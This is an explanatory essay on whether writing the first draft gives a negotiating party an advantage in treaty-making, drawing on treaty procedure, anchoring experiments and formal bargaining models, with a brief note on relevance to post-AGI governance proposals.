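# First-Draft Advantage and Single Negotiating Texts in Treaty-Making

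## What first-draft advantage means and how treaty texts are made

First-draft advantage is the benefit a party to a negotiation gains by writing the first version of the agreement. Professional negotiators tend to believe in it. *Is There a First-Drafter Advantage in M&A?* (Badawi and de Fontenay, 2019), a study of merger contracts, reports that transactional lawyers treat the power of the first draft as an article of faith. It opens with advice from a partner at a top-five US law firm, "Always grab the pen". It is harder to say whether the advice holds for treaties, because a treaty may have nearly two hundred authors and take a decade to finish.

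The question also matters for post-AGI governance, the rules and institutions for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across cognitive work. People are already proposing such rules, well before any formal talks. If early wording tends to last, the people who draft these proposals may have more influence than their position suggests, and their mistakes may last too.

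### From mandate to binding treaty

The *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook* (Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues, 2024) explains to delegates how environmental treaties are made. Work usually begins with a mandate, a resolution of the UN General Assembly or the UN Environment Assembly that sets the objective and the terms on which states may take part. A text can come much later. In the talks on plastic pollution, the mandate came in March 2022 and the zero draft, the first full text in circulation, a year and a half later, in September 2023, according to the Business Coalition for a Global Plastics Treaty. The chair of the negotiating committee published the 31-page draft as the basis for delegates' work that November, according to *'Zero draft' lends shape to global plastics treaty*, a trade-press report by Trellis.

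Delegates next put square brackets around whatever they do not accept, often adding alternatives, and unbracketed wording moves forward. A 1998 draft of the Biosafety Protocol, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms, contained an article that opened "The Party of [import][export][may][shall][notify]". Negotiators had not yet agreed which country would have to notify, or whether notification would be required at all. Kulovesi and colleagues advise delegates to have a reason ready for each one they add, since the chair and other parties will press to limit the number of brackets, and a text with too many may lose its standing as a basis for talks.

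Delegates then revise the draft in working groups and small informal meetings, and sometimes the chair introduces a new text. On the fifth day of the biosafety meeting in Cartagena in February 1999, the chair introduced a text with some key provisions that differed significantly from those in the draft delegates had received beforehand. "The first draft" can therefore mean several documents, and a study that compares a treaty with only one of them may miss the one that influenced the treaty.

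The conference then adopts a final text and states sign it. Signature alone rarely binds a state to the treaty's obligations, though a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state usually becomes bound by ratifying the treaty or taking an equivalent step under domestic law, which can take years. Japan signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in April 1998 and accepted it in June 2002. The treaty enters into force only when enough states have consented to be bound. The Ramsar Convention on wetlands needed seven and the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants needed 50, while the Paris Agreement on climate change required at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions.

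Most environmental treaties also forbid reservations, the statements by which a state exempts itself from particular clauses. A government that dislikes one article must accept it or stay out of the whole treaty. This makes the wording matter more, and it means that even if a drafter gets the wording they want at the conference, a national parliament can still refuse to ratify the treaty.

### Who holds the pen

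The first draft of a treaty can come from several kinds of author. The United Nations' *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985), a report by the Secretary-General on how multilateral treaties are made, found that initial drafts came from governments, intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations, secretariats and individual experts. At the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal specialists, a special rapporteur writes the first version of almost every provision. A mediator or chair may also keep a single negotiating text, a draft that they revise in response to criticism from all sides.

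Mixed authorship is also common. For the Stockholm Convention, the negotiating committee asked its secretariat for a basic text. For the Biosafety Protocol, the secretariat drafted the less controversial provisions, countries submitted their own wording on the key issues, and the chair turned those submissions into a negotiating text. Kulovesi and colleagues advise each delegation to consider which route suits it, and especially whether a secretariat's text would properly reflect its views.

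When a neutral chair or secretariat writes the first draft, any advantage belongs to whichever delegation got its wording into the text. A Canadian delegation did this in the Stockholm talks, where it laid the groundwork from the third session onward for a proposal that it inserted into the negotiating text.

Organisations also differ over when to start drafting. The International Labour Organization (ILO) puts precisely worded provisions to governments in its first questionnaire, before any conference has debated the subject. The Hague Conference on Private International Law generally waits until the second meeting of its experts. The United Nations report explains that organisations wait so that early wording does not steer attention and inhibit a free exchange of views. Experienced officials evidently expect first wordings to stick, but their expectation is only weak evidence that this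 happens in treaties. The same report found no particular significance in who had first proposed making a treaty.

### Advantage and mere survival

A precise definition needs a comparison with something that did not happen. Take two parties, A and B. Let V(A drafts) be the value to A of the outcome when A writes the first text, and V(B drafts) the value to A of the outcome when B writes it, with the parties, their power and their deadlines unchanged. Then:

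First-draft advantage for A = V(A drafts) − V(B drafts)

Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, so the other must be estimated. The result can be zero, or it can be negative, for instance if A's draft is so one-sided that B leaves the negotiations.

Text survival, the share of a draft's wording or provisions found in the signed agreement for whatever reason, is much easier to measure, because anyone who has both documents can count it. A high count doesn't prove that the draft influenced the outcome. The United Nations report describes seven early environmental agreements whose final conferences made relatively few changes to the texts before them. But government and secretariat experts had already prepared those texts, with periodic consultations between governments, so the drafts may have recorded what states were ready to accept.

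When much of a first draft survives into the final treaty, there are at least three possible explanations. The draft may have caused the outcome, because the other side lacked the time, attention or votes to change it. The drafter may have foreseen what everyone would accept. Or the draft may have been written by a strong party that would have prevailed from any starting point.

A hypothetical case shows why overlap cannot distinguish between them. Northland, upstream on a river, and Southland, downstream, negotiate a treaty on dam releases. Northland drafts ten articles. Nine survive, including one that requires Northland to give ten days' notice before it opens the gates. Southland had hoped for a longer notice period. In every row below, 90% of the draft survives, and only the last two columns differ.

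| What was really going on | Notice if Northland drafts | Notice if Southland drafts | Northland's gain from drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation: delegates had no time to reopen the clause | 10 days | 14 days | 4 fewer days of notice |
| Foresight: river forecasts reach only ten days ahead, and both sides know it | 10 days | 10 days | None |
| Power: Northland can do without a treaty and refuses to exceed ten days | 10 days | 10 days, after Northland strikes out 14 | None |

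The archive would hold the same draft and the same treaty in all three cases, which differ only in the column for the draft that Southland never wrote.

Badawi and de Fontenay summarise economists' general argument for the foresight explanation. Well-informed parties should agree on the non-price terms that maximise their joint gain, then divide that gain through the price. On this view, a first draft is only a starting point, and if most of it survives, that is because its author chose a good precedent. The argument assumes that changes are easy to negotiate, which probably doesn't hold for a long treaty with a fixed closing date.

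The power explanation has real cases behind it. Banks' lawyers traditionally drafted the documents for large corporate loans, and Badawi and de Fontenay report that the biggest private equity firms have used their bargaining power to take that right away from them. Where strength decides who drafts, drafters will do well on average even if drafting is worth nothing. (The firms' willingness to spend bargaining power on the pen does suggest that they, at least, think it is worth something.)

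Trade agreements raise the same difficulty. *Who Wrote the TPP?* (2016) quotes an article by Todd Allee and Andrew Lugg, who compared the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a Pacific trade pact, with 74 earlier agreements that its members had signed. The ten closest matches were all agreements of the United States, which was also the largest economy in the negotiations. *Is the European Union trade deal with Canada new or recycled?* treats such borrowed language as crucial information about each party's influence, while noting the power asymmetry in the TPP case. Frank (2023) raises the possibility that TPP text also carried American influence into the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific agreement to which the United States does not belong.

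### Evidence that could tell them apart

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of drafting is an experiment that chooses drafters at random. Drafters will then be, on average, no stronger or shrewder than their counterparts, so a difference in results must come from drafting. Governments do not choose drafters at random, so studies of real agreements need another method, such as matching. Badawi and de Fontenay used it to compare buyer-drafted with seller-drafted mergers of similar size, payment and industry. Matching controls only for recorded characteristics, and bargaining power is poorly recorded.

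When news of a pending merger leaks, the lawyers have to hurry. Badawi, de Fontenay and Nyarko (2023), in *The Value of M&A Drafting*, found that agreements for leaked deals stayed closer to their template than agreements for other deals based on the same template. If leaked deals otherwise resemble the rest, this difference points to haste, because a leak does not improve the template or strengthen its author's bargaining position. The finding supports the idea that a draft can affect the outcome because lawyers lack time to change it, but it does not show which side gained.

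To study a single treaty, a historian has to work through the record of the talks. *What are Negotiated Texts?*, by the Quill Project, a research group that studies how constitutions and similar documents took shape, describes negotiation as a series of decisions to accept or reject pieces of text across many interim drafts. The historian can examine each of these decisions. If Southland struck out the ten-day clause twice and Northland restored it twice, power is the likely explanation. If nobody ever mentioned the clause, foresight and haste are equally plausible, and only internal notes or interviews might show which is right.

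Drafters outside the negotiations face a stricter test of influence. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, hold that a non-governmental organisation has influence when it intentionally transmits information that changes what negotiators do. Finding the same phrase in a campaign group's pamphlet and a treaty is not enough to meet that standard. There must also be evidence that negotiators read the pamphlet, or heard its argument, and acted differently as a result.

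### What limits a draft

A party's outside option is what it gets if it refuses the agreement, and it limits what any draft can achieve. In the hurried version of the river talks, suppose Northland would rather have no treaty than give more than 15 days' notice, and Southland would rather have none than accept fewer than eight. Any figure they both sign must then lie between eight and 15 days, whoever drafts, so drafting can shift that clause by at most seven days. A better outside option for either side narrows the range. Badawi and de Fontenay offer a similar reason why drafters might gain less in auctions, where other bidders are available.

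Treaty conferences usually decide by consensus. The chair asks whether there is consensus and, if no participant formally objects, declares the matter decided without a vote. In principle, this gives every state a veto and forces the drafter to satisfy the most reluctant one. In practice, the veto is difficult to use because a delegation must object openly, often after consulting its capital. Kulovesi and colleagues advise delegations to be very certain before they object. A clause that forty governments mildly dislike can therefore pass if none of them dislikes it enough to stop the conference.

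Two-party bargaining has no equivalent of those forty silent governments. Zartman (1994) warned in *International Multilateral Negotiation* that negotiation theory assumed two parties and might be entirely invalid for negotiations with more. Evidence from contracts between one buyer and one seller should therefore be given somewhat less weight when applied to treaties.

The kind of issue also matters. On a distributive issue, one side's gain is the other's loss, as with each extra day of notice in the river treaty. On an integrative issue, trades can help both sides. In *Processes for Impasse Resolution*, Wagner (1991) reports three ways to find solutions that do this: enlarge the resource, exchange concessions according to what each side values most (such as territory for security), or share something that both want for the same reasons. Suppose Southland cares most about flood warnings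 and Northland about the cost of repairing its dam. A draft that trades longer notice for a contribution to repairs could leave both better off than one that splits the difference on each point. Its author would then have a first-draft advantage as fully defined, and the other side would have no reason to regret letting it write the draft.

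## Anchoring by a first offer

A first draft might change the outcome of a negotiation by anchoring the people who read it. Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgments and counteroffers toward it. A buyer who has heard a high asking price for a house tends to bid more than one who has heard a low price for the same house, even if neither price is good evidence of what the house is worth.

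Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring. The older one, insufficient adjustment, goes back to 1974 work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A person starts from the anchor, moves away from it and stops at the first figure that seems plausible, because going further takes effort. Suppose Southland's officials in the river treaty talks would find any notice period between 11 and 14 days plausible. If Northland opens with eight days, they work upwards and stop at 11. If the talks start from 20 days, they work downwards and stop at 14.

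The other explanation, selective accessibility, is that people who consider an anchor think of facts that fit it, and those facts then weigh more heavily in their judgment. *First offers in negotiations*, a research review by Oesch and Galinsky, describes an experiment in which a high price for a car made people think of luxury features, reliability and low mileage. A low price led mechanics to focus on worn belts and a failing clutch, according to HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*. On this account, Northland's eight days would remind Southland's officials of the floods for which a week's warning had been enough.

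The two accounts lead to different advice. More time and effort should help if people stop adjusting too soon, but if the anchor brings supporting facts to mind, more time may only lead people to think of more such facts. In *The Effect of Response Timing in Negotiations*, Teichmann (2025) sets out both arguments and concludes that theory alone cannot settle whether a negotiator should answer an opening offer quickly or slowly.

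A first offer can also sway people without any bias on their part, because it is evidence of what the other side might accept. Oesch and Galinsky point out that a recipient without better information will use it to estimate the other side's limit.

### The founding experiments

Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, ran three experiments that set off much of the later research. In one of them, participants bargained over the price of a factory. When buyers opened, the average price was $19.7 million, and when sellers opened it was $24.8 million, as Outlook Business' *Focusing on the small things* reports. This is the comparison that the definition of first-draft advantage calls for, with an offer in place of a draft:

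Seller's advantage from opening = $24.8 million − $19.7 million = $5.1 million

The researchers told participants which side would open. This matters because negotiators with better alternatives are more likely to open when they can choose, as Oesch and Galinsky report. The advantage of opening appeared both face to face and by email. In simulated price negotiations between experienced managers, first offers accounted for over half of the variance in outcomes.

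### The effect of moving first across many studies

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 effects, each a measured comparison or correlation, from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Only 28 of the studies compared people who moved first with people who moved second. Most of the others examined how the size of an opening offer affected the result.

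To combine prices, salaries and points, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations:

g = J × (average result of first movers − average result of second movers) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how widely results vary within the two groups. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate differences. If many pairs of students played the river negotiation and their agreed notice periods had a standard deviation of two days, a g of 0.42 would mean the side that opened did better by about 0.84 of a day.

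Petrowsky and colleagues found that negotiators benefit on average from making the first offer. From the average effect, they estimate that 60 of every 100 negotiators gain by moving first, while the other 40 gain nothing or lose. The effect varies widely, and they expect its true size in 80% of comparable studies to fall between −0.32 (a modest loss) and 1.16 (a very large gain).

| Effect of moving first | Studies | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
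|---|---|---|---|
| All negotiations | 28 | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.65 |
| One issue | 18 | 0.55 | 0.22 to 0.87 |
| Two issues | 2 | 0.15 | −0.95 to 1.26 |
| Three or more issues | 8 | 0.21 | −0.18 to 0.59 |
| All, corrected with a selection model | 28 | −0.03 | −0.45 to 0.40 |
| All, corrected with a Bayesian average of 36 models | 28 | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.50 |

With three or more issues, the interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no advantage, but also with an advantage as large as the one for a single issue. The difference between the rows was not statistically significant, so the table is not proof that complexity removes the effect.

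The last two rows, which correct for publication bias, are more troubling. Journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a null one, which inflates the average of published studies. A selection model estimates how much more likely, then calculates what the average would be if every study had been published. It estimates the effect of moving first at about zero. The Bayesian method, which weighs many models of publication bias against one another, estimates it at 0.10, or about five hours of notice in the river game.

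Petrowsky and colleagues applied seven such methods, with conflicting results. One left a significant effect of 0.32, another gave −0.13, and two detected no bias to correct. The team still concludes that first-offer effects are real, and it has good grounds for saying so about ambitious openings. The evidence that going first is itself an advantage is much weaker than negotiation textbooks suggest. Only six of the 90 studies had registered their hypotheses in advance.

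### Opening ambitiously

A negotiator who already has the first move must still decide how much to ask for. Petrowsky and colleagues found a much larger effect for this choice. Ambitious openings beat moderate ones with a g of 1.14, based on 187 effects from 38 studies. Both groups in these comparisons went first, so the figure does not measure the value of going first. It can help a negotiator decide what to put in a draft, but not whether to fight for the right to write one.

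The effect size also depends on how far apart the experimenters set the two openings. A one per cent increase in that gap raised the effect by about 0.045 on average. In one experiment by Leib and colleagues, an opening of $350,200 against one of $150,200 produced a g of 17, while $150,200 against $149,800 produced 0.07. An average over such designs shows that opening offers strongly influence replies, but negotiators cannot use it to predict how large the effect will be.

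Ambitious openings led to more failed negotiations (g = −0.42, where the minus sign marks a worse result for the person who made the offer) and left the other side less satisfied (g = −0.40). Corrections for publication bias hardly changed either result. The figures for gains cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, so they overstate the benefit of an ambitious opening. Suppose a moderate opening leads to a deal 90% of the time and earns 10 points per deal, while an ambitious one leads to a deal 75% of the time and earns 12. Both then earn an average of nine points per negotiation.

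Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two experiments in which participants recruited online in the United States played buyers. In the first, 1,052 people negotiated the price of a pharmaceutical plant for which they could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. In the second, 1,069 people negotiated the purchase of a café, which involved several issues and left room for trade-offs. The seller followed a script and refused every counteroffer below its opening demand, up to the buyer's fourth and last.

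Higher openings drew higher counteroffers in both settings. The opening explained 32% of the variation in buyers' final counteroffers for the plant and 18% for the café, which supports the idea that first offers matter less when there is more to discuss. Higher openings also made buyers expect failure and think worse of the relationship. Since the seller always opened, neither experiment tested the advantage of moving first. The scripted seller also never conceded, so the final counteroffer is only a proxy for a negotiated price.

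Buyers in the experiments also reported what they had been thinking, and their answers fit neither account of anchoring well. Those who faced higher openings reported thinking less about the plant's good points, although selective accessibility predicts the opposite. They also felt more strongly that they had moved far enough from the seller's figure, and in dollars they had moved further from $36 million than others had from $26 million. The paper's abstract attributes the effect on counteroffers to selective accessibility, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Perceived power was a better explanation, since a higher opening made the seller seem stronger and buyers who saw a strong seller offered more. Anger was the best predictor of whether buyers expected the talks to fail.

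The effect of an opening offer is much better established than its cause. If perceived power largely explains the effect, the same demand might have less influence coming from a small state than from a large one. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Columbia Business School quotes Galinsky as saying that weak negotiators overcame their lack of power by making the first offer.

### When the first mover loses

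Making the first offer can backfire when the first mover asks for too little. Maaravi and Levy (2017), in *When your anchor sinks your boat*, gave 130 people a picture of a small duck sculpture that the auction house Sotheby's had valued at $350,000 to $500,000. Only those playing the antique dealer learned the valuation. When they made the first offer, the owners asked for $324 on average, and the dealers offered $236,632. Each side would have done far better to let the other make the first offer.

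That was an extreme case, and it involved no actual bargaining. In a later experiment, 43 pairs of students bargained over what a business traveller in Namibia should pay a taxi driver to wait for two hours. The driver knew that the usual rate was about $1.50 an hour, but the traveller did not. The average price was $49.50 when the traveller opened and $11.36 when the driver did. By the same subtraction as before, the driver's advantage from opening was $11.36 − $49.50, or minus $38.14, and the traveller paid $38.14 more by going first. Anchoring still operated, since opening offers and final prices had a correlation of 0.93. Opening hurt both sides because the traveller's anchor was a guess made without knowing the usual rate, while the driver's was the modest local rate.

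Maaravi and Levy suggest making the first offer when both sides know the market value, or when neither does, and waiting in most other cases. They tested only some of these combinations of knowledge, so much of their advice is prediction.

An opening offer can also reveal what its author wants. Loschelder, Swaab and colleagues tested this in *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014). First movers gained as usual when their offers covered only contested issues, but did worse when the offers revealed that both sides wanted the same thing on some issue. A recipient who learns this can pretend to dislike the shared goal and demand a concession for accepting it. If Northland's first draft includes a joint flood-warning centre that Southland also wants, Southland can call the centre a burden and ask for three more days' notice in return.

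Revealing information in a first offer was less of a disadvantage when the recipient was more cooperative, as the Association for Psychological Science's *When to Make the First Move* explains. *The Information-Anchoring Model of First Offers* (Loschelder, Troetschel and colleagues, 2016) uses these results in a model of when moving first helps and when it hurts. In the paper's first experiment, moving first had an effect of 0.66 when the offer revealed nothing, and −1.58 when it was informative and the recipient was self-interested. The samples were small (40 and 25), but the reversal is large.

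### Resisting an anchor

Galinsky and Mussweiler found that making the first offer gave less of an advantage when recipients thought about their opponent's alternatives to a deal, the worst price the opponent would accept, or their own target. All three thoughts direct attention to information that conflicts with the opening offer, which should reduce anchoring if it works through selective accessibility.

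Thinking about the opponent's alternatives, the opponent's limit or one's own target clearly weakens an anchor but can't be relied on to remove it, although Galinsky and Mussweiler describe the effect as eliminated in their experiments. In the figures that Petrowsky and colleagues extracted from those experiments, thinking about the opponent's alternatives reduced the effect on counteroffers from 1.25 to 0.28. In the second experiment, the effect on the final price was 0.48 for recipients who considered the opponent's limit and 1.47 for the comparison group. In the third, it was 0.28 for recipients who focused on their own target and 1.09 for the others. Effects of 0.28 and 0.48 are hard to distinguish from zero with samples of 32 to 40, but they are about as large as the average advantage across all 28 studies.

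A recipient can also respond with an ambitious figure of their own. Teichmann calls this a counter-anchor, which is somewhat weaker than the original anchor and carries the same risk of giving offence. Good information also helps, since Oesch and Galinsky expect anchors to be strongest when facts are scarce. The taxi driver knew the local rate, so he had less need to rely on the traveller's opening figure.

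### From price offers to treaty text

Of the 374 effects that Petrowsky and colleagues collected, 366 come from written scenarios, laboratories or classroom exercises. They also left out anchors set by third parties. A zero draft from a chair or secretariat is a third party's text, so their results apply directly, at most, to drafts that a party to the talks wrote.

No experiment in the collection had more than eight issues, and a treaty can have hundreds. The average effect of 0.21 for three or more issues comes from eight studies. Three of these are the 2016 experiments by Loschelder and colleagues, which lower the average and in which some opening offers revealed information by design. Gunia and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because they used eight issues throughout. They found that moving first had an effect of 0.60 when the two sides' interests were directly opposed, 0.19 when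 they could trade one issue for another, and 0.13 when some interests coincided. Each figure rests on only about 40 observations, but the pattern suggests that anchoring would matter most on treaty clauses where one side's gain is the other's loss. If drafters gain throughout a long text, proposal power and similar rules may explain more of that gain than anchoring does.

Most treaty clauses contain no number. An official can move from 8 days' notice to 11, but there is no comparable scale between "shall notify" and "shall endeavour to notify". Selective accessibility could also work on words, since a draft article may lead readers to think of the cases it handles well, but the price experiments do not test this. Even when an agreement contains figures, the drafter may not influence them. In the merger contracts that Badawi and de Fontenay studied, writing the draft did not shift the fees.

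However, wording can change how an anchor works. *Open to offers, but resisting requests* (Majer et al., 2019) compared proposals framed as an offer ("I am offering my A for your B") with proposals framed as a request for the other side's resources. In the second experiment, moving first had an effect of 1.33 with an offer and −1.31 with a request. A treaty draft that begins with what its author will provide might therefore meet less resistance than one that begins with what others must give up, though these experiments used short proposals between two people.

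Unlike the participants in most of these experiments, delegations arrive with a written brief that states their government's own target. Focusing on one's own target was one of the things that weakened the anchor in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, so a brief should protect a well-prepared delegation if the capital writes it before seeing the draft. In the plastics talks, the zero draft appeared about two months before the session that would discuss it. A ministry that prepares its position by annotating such a draft starts from the anchor, and a small ministry with no position of its own has little else to work from.

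Treaty negotiators will also keep meeting, often for decades, whereas 357 of the 374 effects come from one-time encounters. Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach studied the longer-term effects in *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014). According to Maaravi and Levy's summary, negotiators who opened with an extreme offer got better deals, but their counterparts were less satisfied and less willing to deal with them again. In a simulated market, the negotiators who made extreme offers closed fewer deals and earned less in total. This penalty may be smaller for states, which can't replace a neighbour as easily as a trader replaces a supplier. But states can still bring their resentment to the next negotiation, or refuse to ratify.

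## The power to propose and the power of a standing text

Anchoring depends on how people judge an offer, but a drafter can gain even when everyone else judges perfectly. Suppose the rules let one party propose a text and let the others only accept or refuse it. The proposer can then pick the text it likes best from all those the others would accept. This is proposal power, the advantage that the rules give to the party entitled to propose a text.

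### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built the standard model with local public spending in mind. An official, the "agenda setter", proposes a school budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending falls back to a level the law fixes in advance. Residents cannot propose their own budget, so an official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback.

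The same reasoning works for treaties. Imagine three states negotiating limits on a pollutant, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a ban). Lowland wants 30, Midland 50 and Highland 90. Without a treaty, the world stays at the status quo of 20. Each state cares only about how far the outcome is from its own ideal, so it will accept texts up to the point where it has overshot that ideal by as much as the status quo falls short:

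Highest acceptable text = 2 × ideal − status quo

Lowland will therefore go up to 40 and Midland up to 80, while Highland will accept anything on the scale above 20. (*The Cherry-Picking Trap* applies the same rule with the status quo at zero, where the 2026 paper has the responder gain from any policy up to twice its ideal.)

Under majority rule, Highland needs one other vote. It drafts a text at 80, which passes because Midland finds it no worse than the status quo. If Lowland drafts instead, it proposes 30, which passes because both of the others prefer 30 to 20. Highland ends up 50 points closer to its ideal when it drafts than when Lowland does, although nobody makes a mistake in either case.

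Under unanimity, Lowland must agree too. Highland can then get no more than 40 by drafting the text, and Lowland can still get 30 by drafting it, so the choice of drafter changes the result by only 10 points. If any state can propose amendments and a majority decides on them, the result is 50 whoever writes the first text. Lowland and Midland would vote down anything higher in favour of 50, and Midland and Highland would vote down anything lower.

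The drafter's gain also depends on how bad it would be to have no agreement. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

| Status quo | Majority: Highland drafts | Majority: Lowland drafts | Difference | Unanimity: Highland drafts | Unanimity: Lowland drafts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
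| 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

As the status quo becomes more tolerable to Midland and Lowland, Highland has less to threaten them with. Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that a highway department replacing a decrepit bridge can win a bigger budget than one replacing a decent bridge, even if the ideal size of the new bridge is the same. They also concluded that making every agency's budget start again from zero, a reform meant to cut spending, could strengthen agencies whose work voters would hate to lose. A state facing someone else's draft can therefore strengthen its position by improving its own fallback, perhaps through a regional agreement.

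The model assumes a single vote, a setter who knows everyone's preferences and no trading of favours. Rosenthal later acknowledged in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The result of 50 under free amendment also requires the states to disagree along a single scale. Tallberg explains in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006) that when they disagree about several things at once, every proposal can lose to some other proposal and majorities keep shifting. Whoever controls the order of business then regains some of the power that free amendment took away.

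### Alternating offers and impatience

In most talks, a party that dislikes a text can answer with one of its own. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) analysed a game in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain. Each refusal delays agreement, and δ (delta) is the fraction of its value that an agreement keeps if it comes one round later. At δ = 1 delay does not reduce the gain, and at δ = 0.5 each round of delay halves it.

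Call the proposer's share x. The other party can refuse, become the proposer in the next round and take x then, which is worth δx now. The first proposer must therefore offer δx and can keep the rest:

x = 1 − δx, so x = 1 ÷ (1 + δ)

The first proposer gets 0.526 of the gain at δ = 0.9 and 0.667 at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0 it gets everything, as in the take-it-or-leave-it case.

In a conference, impatience is what a delegation loses by waiting for the next text. A government whose coast is flooding loses something every month, and a minister who wants a signing ceremony before an election loses a great deal if it slips past polling day. The loss also depends on the time between texts. If a delegation can answer a draft the same afternoon, δ is close to 1 and proposing first gives almost no advantage. If the next session is a year away, the advantage is larger. If a draft appears on the last night,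 too late for anyone to write another, δ is close to 0.

Patience matters more than writing the first draft. Rubinstein gives the first proposer's share as (1 − δ₂) ÷ (1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the first proposer's patience and δ₂ the other party's. A patient party (0.9) facing an impatient one (0.5) gets 0.909 of the gain if it opens and 0.818 if it doesn't, so the impatient party gets less than a fifth even when it writes the first text. The effect is stronger if each round instead costs each party a fixed sum. The party with lower costs then takes everything if it opens. If its opponent opens, the opponent keeps only what one round costs the lower-cost party. A small mission that can barely afford another session would gain little from drafting.

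Changing the rules can reverse the advantage. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both parties visibly commit to a share before each round. When such commitments are easy to make, but harder for larger shares, the second mover gets the bigger portion, and at δ = 0.9 the first proposer's share drops to 0.474. Governments that announce red lines before a summit are attempting something similar. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) allowed the parties to keep affecting each other while they disagree, as states without a treaty do. Many outcomes then become possible, some after long delays, even though both sides are rational and fully informed. The figure of 0.526 is best read as an illustration of how small the advantage can be when replying is easy.

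### Proposing to a group

With more than two parties, a proposer can play the others off against one another. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, modelled this for a legislature dividing a fixed budget. In the basic version, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, which passes if it gets enough votes. If it fails, the budget loses value and the next proposer is again chosen at random.

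Suppose there are n members and a proposal needs q votes, including the proposer's own. A member who votes no can expect an average share of 1/n in the next round, worth δ/n today. The proposer buys the necessary votes at that price and keeps what is left:

Proposer's share = 1 − (q − 1) × δ ÷ n

If five members divide a budget that delay does not shrink, a proposer who needs three votes keeps 60%, gives two partners 20% each and gives the other two nothing. If all five must agree, everyone gets 20% and the proposer has no advantage. When each round of delay destroys 10% of the budget (δ = 0.9), the proposer under unanimity gets 28% and the others get 18% each. This 10-point gap equals 1 − δ, the share of the budget lost in one more round, regardless of the number of members. In this model, then, a drafter's advantage under consensus comes entirely from the other parties' wish to avoid delay.

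Laboratory experiments support the direction of these predictions better than their size. Participants in Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) divided money in committees of five. Some committees voted on each proposal as it stood, while others first let another member amend it. Proposers took more than their partners under both rules. Allowing amendments made the division more equal but delayed agreement. According to Agranov's survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), proposers in this experiment took much less than the theory predicts, even after playing many times. Open amendment may also be a weaker safeguard than it first appeared. Britz and Gersbach reworked the theory in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted.

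Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, analysed the data from every majority-rule experiment on the model through 2018. Proposers demanded larger shares than others, most groups agreed without delay, and the most common coalition was the smallest that could win. After a proposal failed, players retaliated against the proposer and its supporters, although the theory assumes that players forget past rounds. If proposers expect this retaliation, it may explain why they don't demand more.

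Experience and conversation moved results closer to the theory in these majority-rule games. Agranov's survey reports that when members could send private messages, those who feared exclusion told the proposer how little they would accept, and the proposer chose those who asked for the least. When every member had to agree, talk moved results away from the theory. Most of it was public and about fairness, and the divisions became more equal. In another experiment in the survey, Kagel, Sung and Winter separated the right to propose from the right to veto and found that the veto was worth more.

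These results suggest that the drafter has a modest advantage at a treaty conference that decides by consensus. Some advantage may remain because proposers still took more than anyone else in unanimity experiments where players could not talk, and because delegates use their veto less freely than laboratory players do.

### The standing text as default

In all of these models, a failed proposal is discarded. A conference draft usually remains the working text while delegates argue about it. A standing text is a draft that stays as it is unless enough parties agree to change it. Delegates then have two defaults. They keep the status quo if the talks collapse, and the conference will ask them to sign the standing text if nobody manages to amend it.

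Return to the three states, with the status quo at 20, and suppose that every change to the text requires everyone's consent.

| Standing text | Can the three agree to change it? | Who would join it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Yes, all prefer 30 | All three |
| 35 | No | All three |
| 60 | No | Midland and Highland |
| 85 | No | Highland |
| 95 | Yes, all prefer 90 | Highland |

Any draft between 30 and 90 remains unchanged, since Lowland objects to raising it and Highland objects to lowering it. But Lowland will refuse to join a treaty above 40, because it would be better off with no treaty. A text at 60 can therefore remain unchanged throughout the conference and still fail when governments decide whether to ratify.

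Highland has good reason to prevent this if the treaty needs all three states, because it too prefers 40 to the status quo. But it can't be sure where Lowland's limit lies. Lowland would like 30, so it has a strong incentive to say that it cannot go above 32. If Highland has heard such claims before, it may dismiss a genuine refusal as a bluff and leave the text at 60. If two ratifications are enough for the treaty to enter into force, Midland and Highland can go ahead without Lowland, and Highland may prefer a treaty at 60 between two states to one at 40 among three.

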